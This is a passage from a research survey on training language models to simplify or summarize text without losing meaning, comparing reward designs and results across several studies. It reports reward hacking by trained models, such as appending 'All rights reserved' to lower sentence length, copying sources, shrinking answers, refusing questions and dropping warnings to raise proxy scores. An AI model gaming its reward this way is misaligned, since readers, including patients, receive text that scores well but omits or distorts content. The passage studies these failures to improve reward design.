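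Judges can also let the parties check AI output by publishing it. In a 2024 insurance dispute, the US judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", a central question in the case. Corbo reports that he also asked about "toboggan". ChatGPT mentioned only the sled, although in some regions the word also means a kind of cap. The models in Ellinger and colleagues' study similarly dropped meanings from their simple definitions. The omission didn't affect Newsom's case, but it could decide a claim over stolen clothing. Newsom published his questions and ChatGPT's answers and recommended that other judges do the same, so a lawyer who knew about the cap could have objected. If judges filed their AI summaries with the case in the same way, the parties and an appeal court could check them for missing facts.

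## Training models to write simply without losing meaning

Most of the simplified texts described so far came from general-purpose models prompted to use plain language. Developers can also train a model to write plainly by rewarding easy words and short sentences. This reward doesn't measure whether the text keeps its original meaning, so by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument, we should expect some meaning to be lost unless the developer adds something to preserve it.

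### Easy words and short sentences as the reward

Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to rewrite scientific abstracts for readers without a college degree. They started from a version that had learned to imitate about 3,000 "significance statements", which researchers write for scientists outside their field. These statements were less than one school grade easier than the abstracts, so imitating them could simplify the text only slightly. The team then used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for short sentences and one for words that are common in English Wikipedia ("big" scored 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3).

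The balance between these rewards strongly affected the output. When the researchers rewarded only a standard readability formula, the model began compressing abstracts, sometimes into a single sentence. When they combined the two rewards but gave sentence length too much weight, the model added short closing phrases such as "All rights reserved," which lower the average sentence length. Adding that phrase to the kidney note would cut its Flesch-Kincaid grade from 10.5 to 8.6 without making any of the note easier to read.

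With better weights, the abstracts' reading level fell by about six grades on one formula and five on Flesch-Kincaid, about twice the drop from imitation alone.

Neither reward measured whether the rewrites preserved meaning. The only safeguards were the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and the researchers' decision to keep the version of the model from just before its text began to deteriorate. They found no hallucinations, but they checked the rewrites of only ten abstracts. If a quarter of all rewrites contained a hallucination, a sample of ten would still include none about one time in twenty.

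The three raters, a librarian, a linguist and an information scientist, found omissions harder to judge. One abstract reported that zinc inhibits the "outward movement" of a sensor in a cell channel, and the rewrite said that it prevents "the channel's parts from moving". The rewrite overgeneralizes if zinc blocks only outward movement, but the raters couldn't tell whether that was the case.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, measured the loss of content more directly, although their models answered patients' questions instead of rewriting a text. They rewarded responses for being close to a sixth-grade reading level and for avoiding medical terms, then tested whether a second model could answer multiple-choice questions from each response. Using Llama 3.1 8B's responses to requests for advice, the second model chose correctly 73% of the time when a prompt asked for simple language,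 but 65% after training. One trained model's response about cholesterol drugs named statins but lumped the other classes together.

Training didn't always do worse than prompting, though. It raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score on requests for advice from 70% to 75%. When only prompted for a sixth-grade answer, the model had written at a grade level of 3.6, and training raised that to 5.3. A model that aims for a specific grade level can lose less meaning than one that writes as simply as possible.

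### How Re-RIGHT scores a rewrite

Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, add an explicit reward for preserving meaning. Their system, Re-RIGHT, simplifies English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese texts for language learners. The English levels run from A1, for beginners, to C2. The system trains on difficult Wikipedia texts and lists that give the levels of about 44,000 words, and needs no human-written simplifications. Each rewrite receives three scores.

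The vocabulary score ignores names and function words such as "the". It is the share of the remaining words that are at or below the target level, minus the same share for the source:

$$r_{\text{vocab}} = \left(\frac{\text{words at or below the level}}{\text{all words counted}}\right)_{\text{rewrite}} - \left(\frac{\text{words at or below the level}}{\text{all words counted}}\right)_{\text{source}}$$

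Words missing from the list count as too hard. Because the score depends on the share of hard words, a model can raise it by deleting them as well as by replacing them. "Ibuprofen" is unlikely to be on a beginner's list, so a rewrite might score higher without it.

The meaning score penalizes such deletions. For each source sentence, software finds the most similar group of one to four rewritten sentences, and an entailment model checks whether the sentence implies the group and vice versa. The source sentence scores 1 if both implications hold, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The meaning score is the average over all source sentences, except that a rewrite with fewer sentences than the source gets 0.

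Checking whether the rewrite implies the source is what detects omissions. It also penalizes sensible trimming, but Re-RIGHT isn't meant to trim.

The third score, for coherence, comes from a larger language model that rates how natural the rewrite is from 0 to 100. If $s$ is that rating divided by 100, then

$$r_{\text{coherence}} = \max\left(1 - \left(\frac{1-s}{0.4}\right)^2,\ 0\right),$$

minus a penalty of at most 0.05 for copying hard words from the source. A rating of 90 therefore gives 0.94, a rating of 80 gives 0.75, and 60 or less gives nothing. This discourages stilted or repetitive sentences made entirely of easy words.

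The total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = 2\,r_{\text{vocab}} + 1\,r_{\text{meaning}} + 1\,r_{\text{coherence}}.$$

Jeong and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error. They then train the model with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight versions of the same passage, and each version's reward is compared with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{average of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

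Training makes versions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Even a poor version can become more likely if it scores better than the model's other attempts, and the weights determine which attempts score better.

Suppose the attempts at the kidney note include rewrite C, which keeps every fact, and a new rewrite, D: "Fewer old people with bad kidneys went to hospital if they took the drug. The drug worked well." The vocabulary and coherence scores in the table are invented, while the meaning scores are what a sound entailment model should give.

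| | Vocabulary | Meaning | Coherence | Total with meaning weight 0.5 | Total with meaning weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.60 | **2.10** |
| D | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.90 | **1.83** | 1.95 |

D's first sentence scores 0.5 because the source implies it but it doesn't imply the source. Its second sentence is unrelated to the ibuprofen warning, so the warning scores 0 and the average is 0.25. Training would favour D with a weight of 0.5 on meaning and C with a weight of 1, and the ranking changes at 0.8. The cheerful sentence "The drug worked well" also helps D, because without it D would have fewer sentences than the source and score 0 for meaning.

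### Removing the reward for meaning

Jeong and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model, with one part of the reward removed or changed. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over all four languages and all levels. The vocabulary score here is the share of words at or below the target level.

| Version | Vocabulary | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
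| All three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| No reward for meaning | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| No reward for coherence | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |
| Each source sentence matched to only one new sentence | 74.0 | 73.3 | 83.7 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that the training objective can cause a loss of meaning, because the model and the training texts stayed the same and only the reward changed. Without a reward for preserving meaning, the model preserved less of it than before training. With that reward, it preserved more than before training and still used much easier words. The coherence score was identical in both cases, so a developer who checked only how naturally the text read would have missed the loss.

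The last row shows why the matching allows several new sentences for each old one. C splits the note's first sentence in two. If the software could match only one half, it would treat the other as missing and penalize a good simplification.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The meaning score in the table is the same measure that training rewarded, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the small entailment model scores highly rather than from preserving meaning better. The score of 52.7 may also overstate how much meaning was lost. If the test kept the rule about sentence counts, a faithful rewrite that merged two sentences would have scored 0.

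On English texts, the trained model also did better than much larger models that had only received instructions. It scored 81.6 for vocabulary and 80.8 for meaning, while GPT-5.2 scored 71.0 and 76.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.7 and 72.0. The larger models were instructed not to omit anything. They didn't use extended reasoning, and newer models have since replaced them.

Vocabulary control carried over to news articles better than faithfulness to the original meaning did. In English, the vocabulary score rose slightly, to 83.0, but the meaning score fell to 74.6. In Japanese, the meaning score fell from 78.0 on Wikipedia to 59.6 on news. News may be harder to rewrite or to score, but developers shouldn't assume that a model trained to be faithful on one kind of text will be faithful on another.

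Some errors happen because no easy word has the right meaning. In a biography of an astronaut, "the Space Shuttle Challenger disaster" became "the Space Shuttle Challenger problem". In an article about pigeons that carried cameras, a camera with a time delay became one that "worked slowly". Both phrases read naturally, but a camera that works slowly is different from one that waits before taking a picture. A short explanation would have been more accurate in both cases.

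### Systems without a direct reward for meaning

Two systems from autumn 2026 also train models to simplify, but neither directly rewards preserving meaning. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakova and Sorokin (2026) adapted YandexGPT, an 8-billion-parameter model, for learners of Russian. The model wrote up to seven simplifications of each text, with instructions to preserve the content. A second model estimated the difficulty of each version, and software paired one that suited the target level with one that suited it less well. The researchers then trained YandexGPT to favour the better-suited version using direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model.

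The difficulty scorer placed 87% of the trained model's rewrites at the right level, but that figure is probably somewhat inflated because the same scorer had chosen the training pairs. The evidence on meaning is more independent because it comes from three native speakers, who rated 60 rewrites from 1 to 5 and lowered the score for missing, changed or invented content.

| Target level | Average words per sentence | Content preserved, educational texts | Content preserved, science texts |
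|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 9.4 | 4.87 | 4.93 |
| A2 | 6.0 | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| A1 | 3.5 | 3.53 | 3.53 |

The simplified texts kept their meaning at levels B1 and A2, even though training did not reward this. One likely reason is that the training pairs came from a model instructed to preserve the content, so many of the simplest candidates were still faithful. The texts also averaged only 24 words, so there was little content to lose.

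At A1, some loss is hard to avoid. A sentence about the high cost of urban land became "The city is expensive", since explaining land prices in three or four beginner's words is close to impossible. But the A1 version of a science text also changed "500 photographs" to "many photos", even though a beginner can read the number 500. The way Mustakova and Sorokin chose their training pairs may have contributed. For A1 they always preferred the simplest candidate, so training never discouraged oversimplifying, whereas for B1 many of the rejected versions were too simple. They didn't have people rate the untrained model's A1 rewrites, so it's unknown how much of the loss came from the training and how much from writing at A1 level.

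*Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion, 2026) used GRPO with a reward based on SARI, which compares the words that a simplification adds, deletes and keeps with those in a human-written reference. This reward protects meaning indirectly, because a rewrite that drops words the reference kept will usually score lower. But SARI, like ROUGE, penalizes faithful paraphrases and barely changes when a "not" is deleted.

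SARI can also reward excess length. The untrained model sometimes kept writing until it reached the length limit, and these texts often scored higher than the same texts cut off at the right point, because the extra words gave the model more chances to match the reference. The researchers therefore added a penalty for exact copying and another for outputs more than five words longer than the reference. If the reference has 20 words, a 30-word rewrite keeps about 14% of its reward.

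This stopped the excessively long texts, but the length penalty applies only to rewrites that are too long. A rewrite that uses ten extra words to explain a technical term loses most of its reward, while one that is ten words too short is penalized only through its SARI score, even though it could be far more dangerous for a patient.

In tests by Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues, the best version of the model, trained on English sentences, raised the SARI score on an expert-written Catalan test from 43.3 to 44.5. Versions trained on machine translations of the same sentences into Catalan and Spanish didn't significantly raise the score. The researchers report no separate measure of meaning, so the higher score doesn't show whether the Catalan texts kept the content of their sources.

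### Google's "minimally lossy" simplifier

The best evidence that text can be simplified without losing much meaning comes from a system that Google built without retraining the model. It was designed to keep all the detail of the source. *Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) announced its release in May 2025 as Simplify, a feature of Google's iPhone app that rewrites a passage the user selects on a web page.

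Guidroz and colleagues improved the instructions for the simplifier in an automated loop:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash simplified 123 short texts using the current prompt.
2. A second Gemini model rated how readable each result was, from 1 to 10.
3. A third split each source into small claims, looked for each claim in the rewrite, and listed claims in the rewrite that had no counterpart in the source.
4. Another model used the scores and errors to write a better prompt, and the loop started again.

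The loop ran 824 times, until the scores stopped improving, and the researchers then picked one of the best prompts by hand. Only the model's instructions and examples changed, though Google describes the model as having "effectively trained itself".

The third step resembles a check of coverage as well as of support, and it grades errors by severity. A missing claim costs 2 points, lost detail 1, lost nuance 2, an invented falsehood 4, and a distortion between 1 and 4. The score for a prompt is

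$$\text{average readability} - \text{average of}\ \frac{\text{error points}}{10}.$$

By this formula, one extra point of readability offsets five missing claims, as many as the whole kidney note contains. It also gives every missing claim the same penalty, so losing the ibuprofen warning would count no more than losing the 18 months. The loop's weights therefore penalized lost content less than the phrase "minimally lossy" suggests.

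The published examples are more faithful to their sources than one would expect from those weights. One source describes experiments with the drug semaglutide in rats and mice. The simplified version keeps all the measurements and says which animals they came from. It is also longer, at about 110 words compared with 90, because it explains terms such as "dopamine metabolites". But it loses a detail where the source refers to the drug's "suppressive effect" on movement caused by alcohol, saying only that the researchers tested how the drug "affected" it.

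In the team's randomized test, readers of the simplified texts answered more questions correctly, which is indirect evidence that the simplifier kept the content. The researchers wrote two questions for each source before they saw the simplified version. If the simplifier had often dropped the facts needed to answer those questions, its readers should have done worse. The advantage was about the same when people had to answer from memory.

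But two questions can test only a small part of a text, and people did worse on some questions after simplification. Guidroz and colleagues say a larger study would have to determine whether this was due to chance or distorted information. The experiment is good evidence that a model can make a short text easier while keeping its main points, but much weaker evidence that the model keeps every warning.

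### What gets lost in a whole document

The source texts in these experiments are short. The Catalan system rewrites single sentences, the Russian one rewrites fragments of about 24 words, and Google developed its prompt on texts averaging 62 words. In a pilot study, Guidroz and colleagues found that people given a long text may search it for the answers instead of trying to understand it, so they used shorter excerpts in the main experiment. This made comprehension easier to measure but left out long texts, which are the ones people most want simplified.

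A model simplifying a ten-page leaflet can skip a one-sentence warning, which it can hardly do when it receives one sentence at a time and has to write something about each. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) cites reports that models merely asked to simplify whole documents often delete a lot and lose information.

A reward that averages over sentences also protects each sentence less as the text grows. In Re-RIGHT, a passage has at most 512 tokens, which might be 20 English sentences. Dropping a one-sentence warning from a passage of that length lowers the meaning score by 0.05. If the text flows better without the warning and the coherence rating rises from 85 to 88, the reward gains the same 0.05. In a document of 100 sentences, dropping the warning would lower the meaning score by only 0.01. The rule against having fewer sentences than the source wouldn't help, because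 the model could split another sentence in two.

Splitting the document into passages, as Re-RIGHT does, makes each sentence a larger share of the text but can separate a claim from the words that limit it. In the home insurance policy, for example, the definition of "Unoccupied" is in a different place from the burglary clause. A model given only the clause could simplify it faithfully and still mislead the customer about when the insurer pays.

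Measures designed for whole documents don't yet fill this gap. *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (2026) scores how smoothly meaning continues from one sentence to the next and whether connecting words are kept. It notes that these scores don't fully capture factual consistency or whether additions and deletions are appropriate.

Developers could give essential sentences more weight in the meaning score. If the warning had a weight of 5 in a passage of 20 sentences and the others had a weight of 1, losing it would lower the score by 5/24, or 0.21, instead of 0.05. Small gains in style would then be much less likely to outweigh that loss. But developers would need to know before training which sentences are essential, and for a patient's leaflet, a pharmacist should decide that rather than an entailment model.

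## Training models to stay faithful to a source

The developers discussed in the last section train mainly for easy wording and then try to protect the meaning. Others train mainly for faithfulness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument implies that this should put readability and coverage at risk if the reward includes neither.

### Short questions with checkable answers

Software can check a one-word answer more easily than a long text. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this difference to design CANOE, a training method described in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. They collected about 30,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple, such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan). For each fact, GPT-4o wrote a passage that included it and a question whose answer is the last item in the triple, in this case "Japan".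 Because the triple supplies the answer, nobody has to label the data.

The team made 10,000 questions this way. Some require the model to combine several facts, and others surround the relevant passage with distracting ones. In half of the questions, the passage is deliberately false. For example, it might give South Korea as Super Mario's country of origin, and the model is then rewarded only for answering "South Korea". A model that relies on its memory earns no reward on these questions, so training pushes it towards using the passage.

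For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer. Three rewards, each 0 or 1, are added together:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{proxy}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The accuracy reward is 1 if the short answer matches the correct one, and the format reward is 1 if the output has the required sections. The proxy reward checks the long answer. Software replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the model the question again, and the reward is 1 if the model still gives the correct short answer.

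The proxy reward works like a question-answering measure with only one question. If the passage were the kidney note and the question were how far admissions fell, a long answer that gave the figures would earn the full reward even if it left out the ibuprofen warning or invented a side effect. Training on such questions could still teach a model to rely on the text in general, so the results on other tasks matter more than the design of the reward.

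In the table, an output counts as faithful if MiniCheck, a trained scorer, finds no unsupported statement in it. GPT-4o rated readability and coherence as measures of quality. Each cell gives the percentage or score before and after training.

| Model | Faithful summaries | Faithful simplifications | Quality of summaries | Quality of simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 → 74.4 | 77.1 → 84.4 | 70.9 → 85.8 | 82.9 → 87.8 |
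| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.4 → 72.4 | 57.8 → 86.1 | 79.4 → 91.5 | 79.0 → 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 68.2 → 75.7 | 82.3 → 91.1 | 90.5 → 91.9 | 83.1 → 89.7 |
| GPT-4o (not trained with CANOE) | 80.7 | 88.1 | 98.5 | 97.5 |

The models became more faithful on two tasks they hadn't practised, and their text became easier to read, at least according to GPT-4o. Three doctoral students compared 90 of the trained Llama model's outputs with those of its untrained version. Si and colleagues report that the students found fewer hallucinations after training and no loss of quality. CANOE's average score is higher than GPT-4o's mainly because of short questions, many of them with false passages, and GPT-4o remained ahead on summaries.

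Nobody measured coverage, meaning how much of the source's content the output keeps. An example that Si and colleagues mark as correct suggests that this was needed. The source text says that the first Pokémon games, Red and Green, came out in Japan for the Game Boy. They were so popular that an enhanced blue version followed, which became the basis for the international Red and Blue. The trained model's simplification says only that Red and Green "were later enhanced and reprogrammed for international release". It omits the console, the games' popularity and the blue version.

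Without the proxy reward, a model trained only on short answers did far worse. It summarized an article about running a comedy club as "Comedy clubs", and its average quality score fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5. Si and colleagues didn't report a faithfulness score for this model, because such fragments make the score meaningless.

Training on false passages may have another drawback. A model that has learned to follow its source even when the source is wrong will presumably copy a mistyped dose from a hospital letter without comment. CANOE's models kept their general knowledge when they answered questions without a passage, but that doesn't show whether they would point out an error in a passage.

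### Preference pairs without human raters

Developers can also train a model on pairs of summaries in which one is more faithful than the other. Human comparisons are expensive, and raters overlook errors, so two research teams generated the pairs automatically. Both used direct preference optimization (DPO). For a source $x$, a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected summary $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

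As before, $\pi$ is a text's probability under the model in training and $\pi_0$ is its probability under the starting model. The formula is the loss for a reward model, with each reward replaced by $\beta$ times the log of the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$. Training reduces the loss by making the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one. At the start, neither probability has changed, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the value both teams used, the loss falls to 0.30 if the preferred summary becomes four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely.

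The model learns from whatever distinguishes the two summaries, so everything depends on how developers make the pairs.

#### Careful decoding against random samples

In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) took both the preferred and the rejected summary from the same model. They produced the preferred one with beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable text. For the rejected one, the model picked each word at random in proportion to its (adjusted) probability. Earlier research had found that beam search gives more faithful summaries.

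They tested the method on Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. AlignScore and FactCC are trained models that score how well a source supports a summary.

| Training of GPT-J | AlignScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the posters' summaries | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| Then human preferences, with reinforcement learning | 83.1 | 54.4 |
| Then human preferences, with DPO | 88.1 | 61.7 |
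| Then beam search preferred to random samples | 91.6 | 72.1 |

The middle rows are evidence that training on human preferences can reduce faithfulness. But Stiennon and colleagues, who collected the comparisons used here, found that labelers rated summaries as more accurate after such training. The two studies used different models and judges. Part of the drop in scores may reflect rewording rather than errors, as in Fu and colleagues' experiment, but the labelers may also have missed errors that the scorers detected.

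The gain in faithfulness didn't make the summaries more popular. GPT-3.5 chose beam-search summaries from the last model in the table over those from the model trained on human preferences with DPO 47.3% of the time. Choi and colleagues suggest that their summaries may be less fluent. Human evaluators chose them in 51 of 100 comparisons, but this is weak evidence of overall preference, because the researchers had deliberately picked 50 cases in which their model's summary had the higher AlignScore and 50 in which the other model's did.

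The method also teaches the model only a crude distinction. GPT-J's random samples had little to do with the posts, so the pairs mostly contrasted sensible summaries with nonsense. When Choi and colleagues instead used summaries from a second careful decoding method as the rejected examples, the two summaries in each pair were similar and neither was reliably more faithful. With these pairs, AlignScore fell sharply to 52.0.

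With each round of training, the summaries became more faithful but included more text copied from the post. By the third round, one summary was almost identical to the post's title.

#### Faithful summaries against damaged ones

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) paired good summaries with copies containing known errors. To make each copy, they had a language model replace names and other specific details with false ones, then reworded one or more sentences to include unsupported information. They kept the style close to the original so that the model being trained would learn to avoid the errors rather than a way of writing.

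They trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. GPT-4o estimated the support rate and rated completeness from 1 to 5 against a reference summary. Each cell gives the results before training, after training to imitate good summaries, and after training on pairs.

| Parameters | Support rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 → 0.73 → 0.77 | 2.57 → 2.54 → 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 → 0.84 → 0.86 | 3.22 → 3.15 → 3.20 |
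| 3 billion | 0.91 → 0.93 → 0.93 | 3.30 → 3.52 → 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 → 0.96 → 0.96 | 3.30 → 3.79 → 3.80 |

Training on pairs barely changed GPT-4o's fluency ratings, and completeness stayed about the same or rose. But the benefit was small, and for the two larger models it was no greater than the benefit of imitation. Model size mattered much more. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's support rate was 23 points higher than the smallest model's, while training on pairs added at most 5 points. This supports the explanation that weak models write unfaithful summaries because they lack the ability to do better, at least at these sizes.

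The amount of damage to the rejected summaries also mattered. When the smallest model was trained on pairs that differed only in swapped details, its support rate was 0.71, slightly worse than with imitation. Adding a little unsupported material to the rejected summaries raised the rate to 0.77, but adding a lot brought it back to 0.71. If a rejected summary is wrong throughout, the model may learn to recognize its general style instead of its errors.

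Because very short summaries tend to score well for faithfulness, Lakara and colleagues compare models by the average of the support rate and completeness. But they used faithfulness alone to choose which version of each model to keep, which could still have favoured versions that said less.

Neither team included pairs in which the rejected summary was accurate but incomplete. For example, the preferred text could be rewrite C of the kidney note, which keeps every fact, and the rejected text could be C without the ibuprofen warning. Developers could make such pairs as easily as Lakara and colleagues made theirs, by deleting a fact instead of falsifying one. They would still have to decide which deletions are harmful, or the model would learn never to shorten anything.

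### Several rewards for summaries of conversations

Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, put faithfulness and coverage in the same reward. They trained models to summarize conversations, where a common mistake is to attribute one person's statement or responsibility to someone else. The models first imitated human summaries and the step-by-step reasoning of a larger model. The team then applied GRPO, the method used for Re-RIGHT, which compares several attempts at the same text. The total reward was

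$$R = R_{\text{BERTScore}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{ROUGE}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{principles}}.$$

The first two terms measure similarity to a human reference summary, and the third favours a similar length. The last term is a model judge's score, weighted 40% for covering key information, 30% for understanding what speakers imply, 20% for faithfulness and 10% for conciseness.

The table compares versions of a Qwen3 model with and without the last term on SAMSum, a collection of short English messenger chats. A hallucination detector measured faithfulness as the support rate, and a separate model estimated human preference.

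| | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, answering directly | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness, reasoning first | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Estimated preference, answering directly | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Estimated preference, reasoning first | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-1, answering directly | 48.9 | 47.4 |
| ROUGE-1, reasoning first | 50.8 | 49.8 |

The gains came with a drop of about one ROUGE point, which hardly seems a loss, because the human reference summaries had a support rate of only 0.75. A model that matched them more closely would also have reproduced some of their unsupported claims. Faithfulness and estimated preference rose together, so the two weren't in conflict here.

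Mei and colleagues didn't measure coverage separately, although it had the largest weight of the four principles. They also added all four at once, so the experiment can't show which helped. Having the judge check for key information may have kept the model from becoming more faithful just by writing less, but testing that would require removing only the coverage criterion.

### Patient narratives tied to the evidence

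Developers can also demand faithfulness in the prompt, without training the model. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) had three models turn 500 simulated records from menstrual-health tracking into summaries for the person tracked. Each record listed facts such as the cycle day, sleep and resting heart rate, often with gaps, and a score for how certain the data were.

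The researchers compared three set-ups. The first prompt asked only for a friendly summary in simple language. The second included rules: make only claims the record supports, use cautious wording when confidence is low, do not suggest a diagnosis, keep important qualifiers and avoid an alarming tone. The third kept the rules and also supplied everyday definitions of medical terms. The table gives the results in that order.

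| Model | Unsupported claims | Uncertain claims stated as definite | Important fields omitted | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.4 → 18.6 → 15.2% | 29.3 → 24.3 → 23.7% | 21.9 → 19.5 → 13.0% | 7.4 → 9.9 → 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 19.0 → 16.5 → 16.2% | 29.9 → 27.5 → 25.1% | 17.6 → 14.7 → 16.7% | 7.6 → 9.7 → 10.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 27.3 → 21.2 → 22.0% | 29.8 → 27.0 → 25.5% | 26.4 → 27.3 → 28.6% | 10.6 → 12.2 → 12.3 |

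All three models preserved uncertainty modestly better under the rules. The measure counts a claim as definite if it lacks a word such as "may" or "likely", so it shows that the models followed the instruction to hedge, but not whether readers would have the right degree of doubt.

Omissions changed less consistently. GPT-4o omitted fewer fields at each step, Qwen did best with the rules alone, and Phi-4-mini got slightly worse. Ayadi and colleagues think Phi-4-mini often explained a reading instead of restating it, and that their entailment model then counted the reading as missing. With the rules and definitions, the summaries grew from about five sentences to about nine, but the longer summaries didn't reliably include more of the record.

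The reading level rose by about two to three grades for GPT-4o and Qwen and by less than two for Phi-4-mini. Most of the increase appeared when the prompts included the rules. Greater faithfulness may not be the cause, because those prompts also dropped the words "friendly" and "simple language" and described the model as a "highly precise clinical summarization assistant", though they still asked for lay language. A fairer test would add the rules to the friendly prompt and change nothing else.

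The definitions also complicate both measures. Explaining a technical term usually means including it, which raises the grade even if the explanation helps. Ayadi and colleagues' first measure of support counted the definitions as unsupported because they weren't in the record. The table uses a corrected version that also accepts claims the supplied definitions support. No patients or clinicians checked the summaries or the scores.

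### Scoring well by copying or saying less

A model rewarded only for supported claims can raise its score in easier ways than by learning to write accurately. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied these shortcuts in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a trained checker classified as supported.

Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check. In one collection of answers that people had labelled, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. If $s_a$ is the support rate of a model's own sentences, $s_c$ that of copied sentences and $\rho$ the share of copied sentences, then the reward is

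$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

At those rates, a model that copies 40% of its sentences from the source scores 0.92. If it copied 70%, it would score 0.95, even though the sentences it writes itself would be no more reliable.

The table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B with this reward. The copied share is the percentage of words that fall in passages copied verbatim. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how often the text contained the expected answers.

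| Training | Reward | Copied | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO, with a penalty for drifting | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

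Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the responses shrank to 14 words and contained far fewer of the expected answers. The support rate alone would have made this look like a great success. Two penalties each blocked one shortcut but left others open. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. With a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer most questions.

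A summarizer could take the same shortcuts. Copying the source can preserve a warning, but it doesn't help a reader who found the original too difficult. Alpaca's summaries of medical trials, which were largely copied, have this problem.

Pham and colleagues propose crediting a model only for sentences that it wrote itself, that add to what the question says, and that the passages support. Their method also compares each sentence with all the others in the group of answers, so a copied sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer. They tested four models on five collections of questions. In the median case, the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Two model judges rated the answers about as good after training as before.

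This improves question answering, but it might not suit every summary. The method gives a copied warning no more credit than an invented one, although exact wording is often safest for warnings and contracts. It also doesn't check for missing facts, so a summary of the kidney note could earn full credit for several original, well-supported sentences about hospital admissions without mentioning ibuprofen.

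### Rewards for coverage

The obvious way to keep a model from saying too little is to reward coverage as well. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* does this by counting claims, while other methods compare the summary's content with the source's.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trains models to answer questions correctly without a source. If an answer contains $T$ claims, of which $F$ are correct, the reward is

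$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,[\text{better than a reference answer}].$$

The first term is nearly the share of correct claims, but the extra 1 favours longer answers. One correct claim out of one scores 0.50, and five out of five score 0.83. The second term adds a bonus for detail that grows more slowly as claims accumulate, and the third discourages padding by having a model compare the whole answer with a reference. Applied to summaries, this reward would discourage one-sentence answers. But the first two terms count every correct claim equally, so a model could replace the ibuprofen warning with a trivial fact without lowering its score on either.

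*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) compares three rewards for training a summarizer: coverage of the sources' topics, precision (keeping to those topics), and the harmonic mean of the two. Rewarding coverage or precision alone improved that measure and worsened the other. Rewarding the harmonic mean balanced them and produced the summaries most similar to the reference summaries. The harmonic mean works because it stays low if either part is low. For a support rate $s$ and coverage $c$, it is $2sc/(s+c)$.

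For the kidney note, with all five facts weighted equally, this gives:

| Output | Support rate | Coverage | Harmonic mean | Words | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug lowered hospital admissions." | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 5 | 10.0 |
| B (no figures, no warning) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 14 | 10.9 |
| The note, copied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 10.5 |
| C (every fact, in plain words) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31 | 7.5 |

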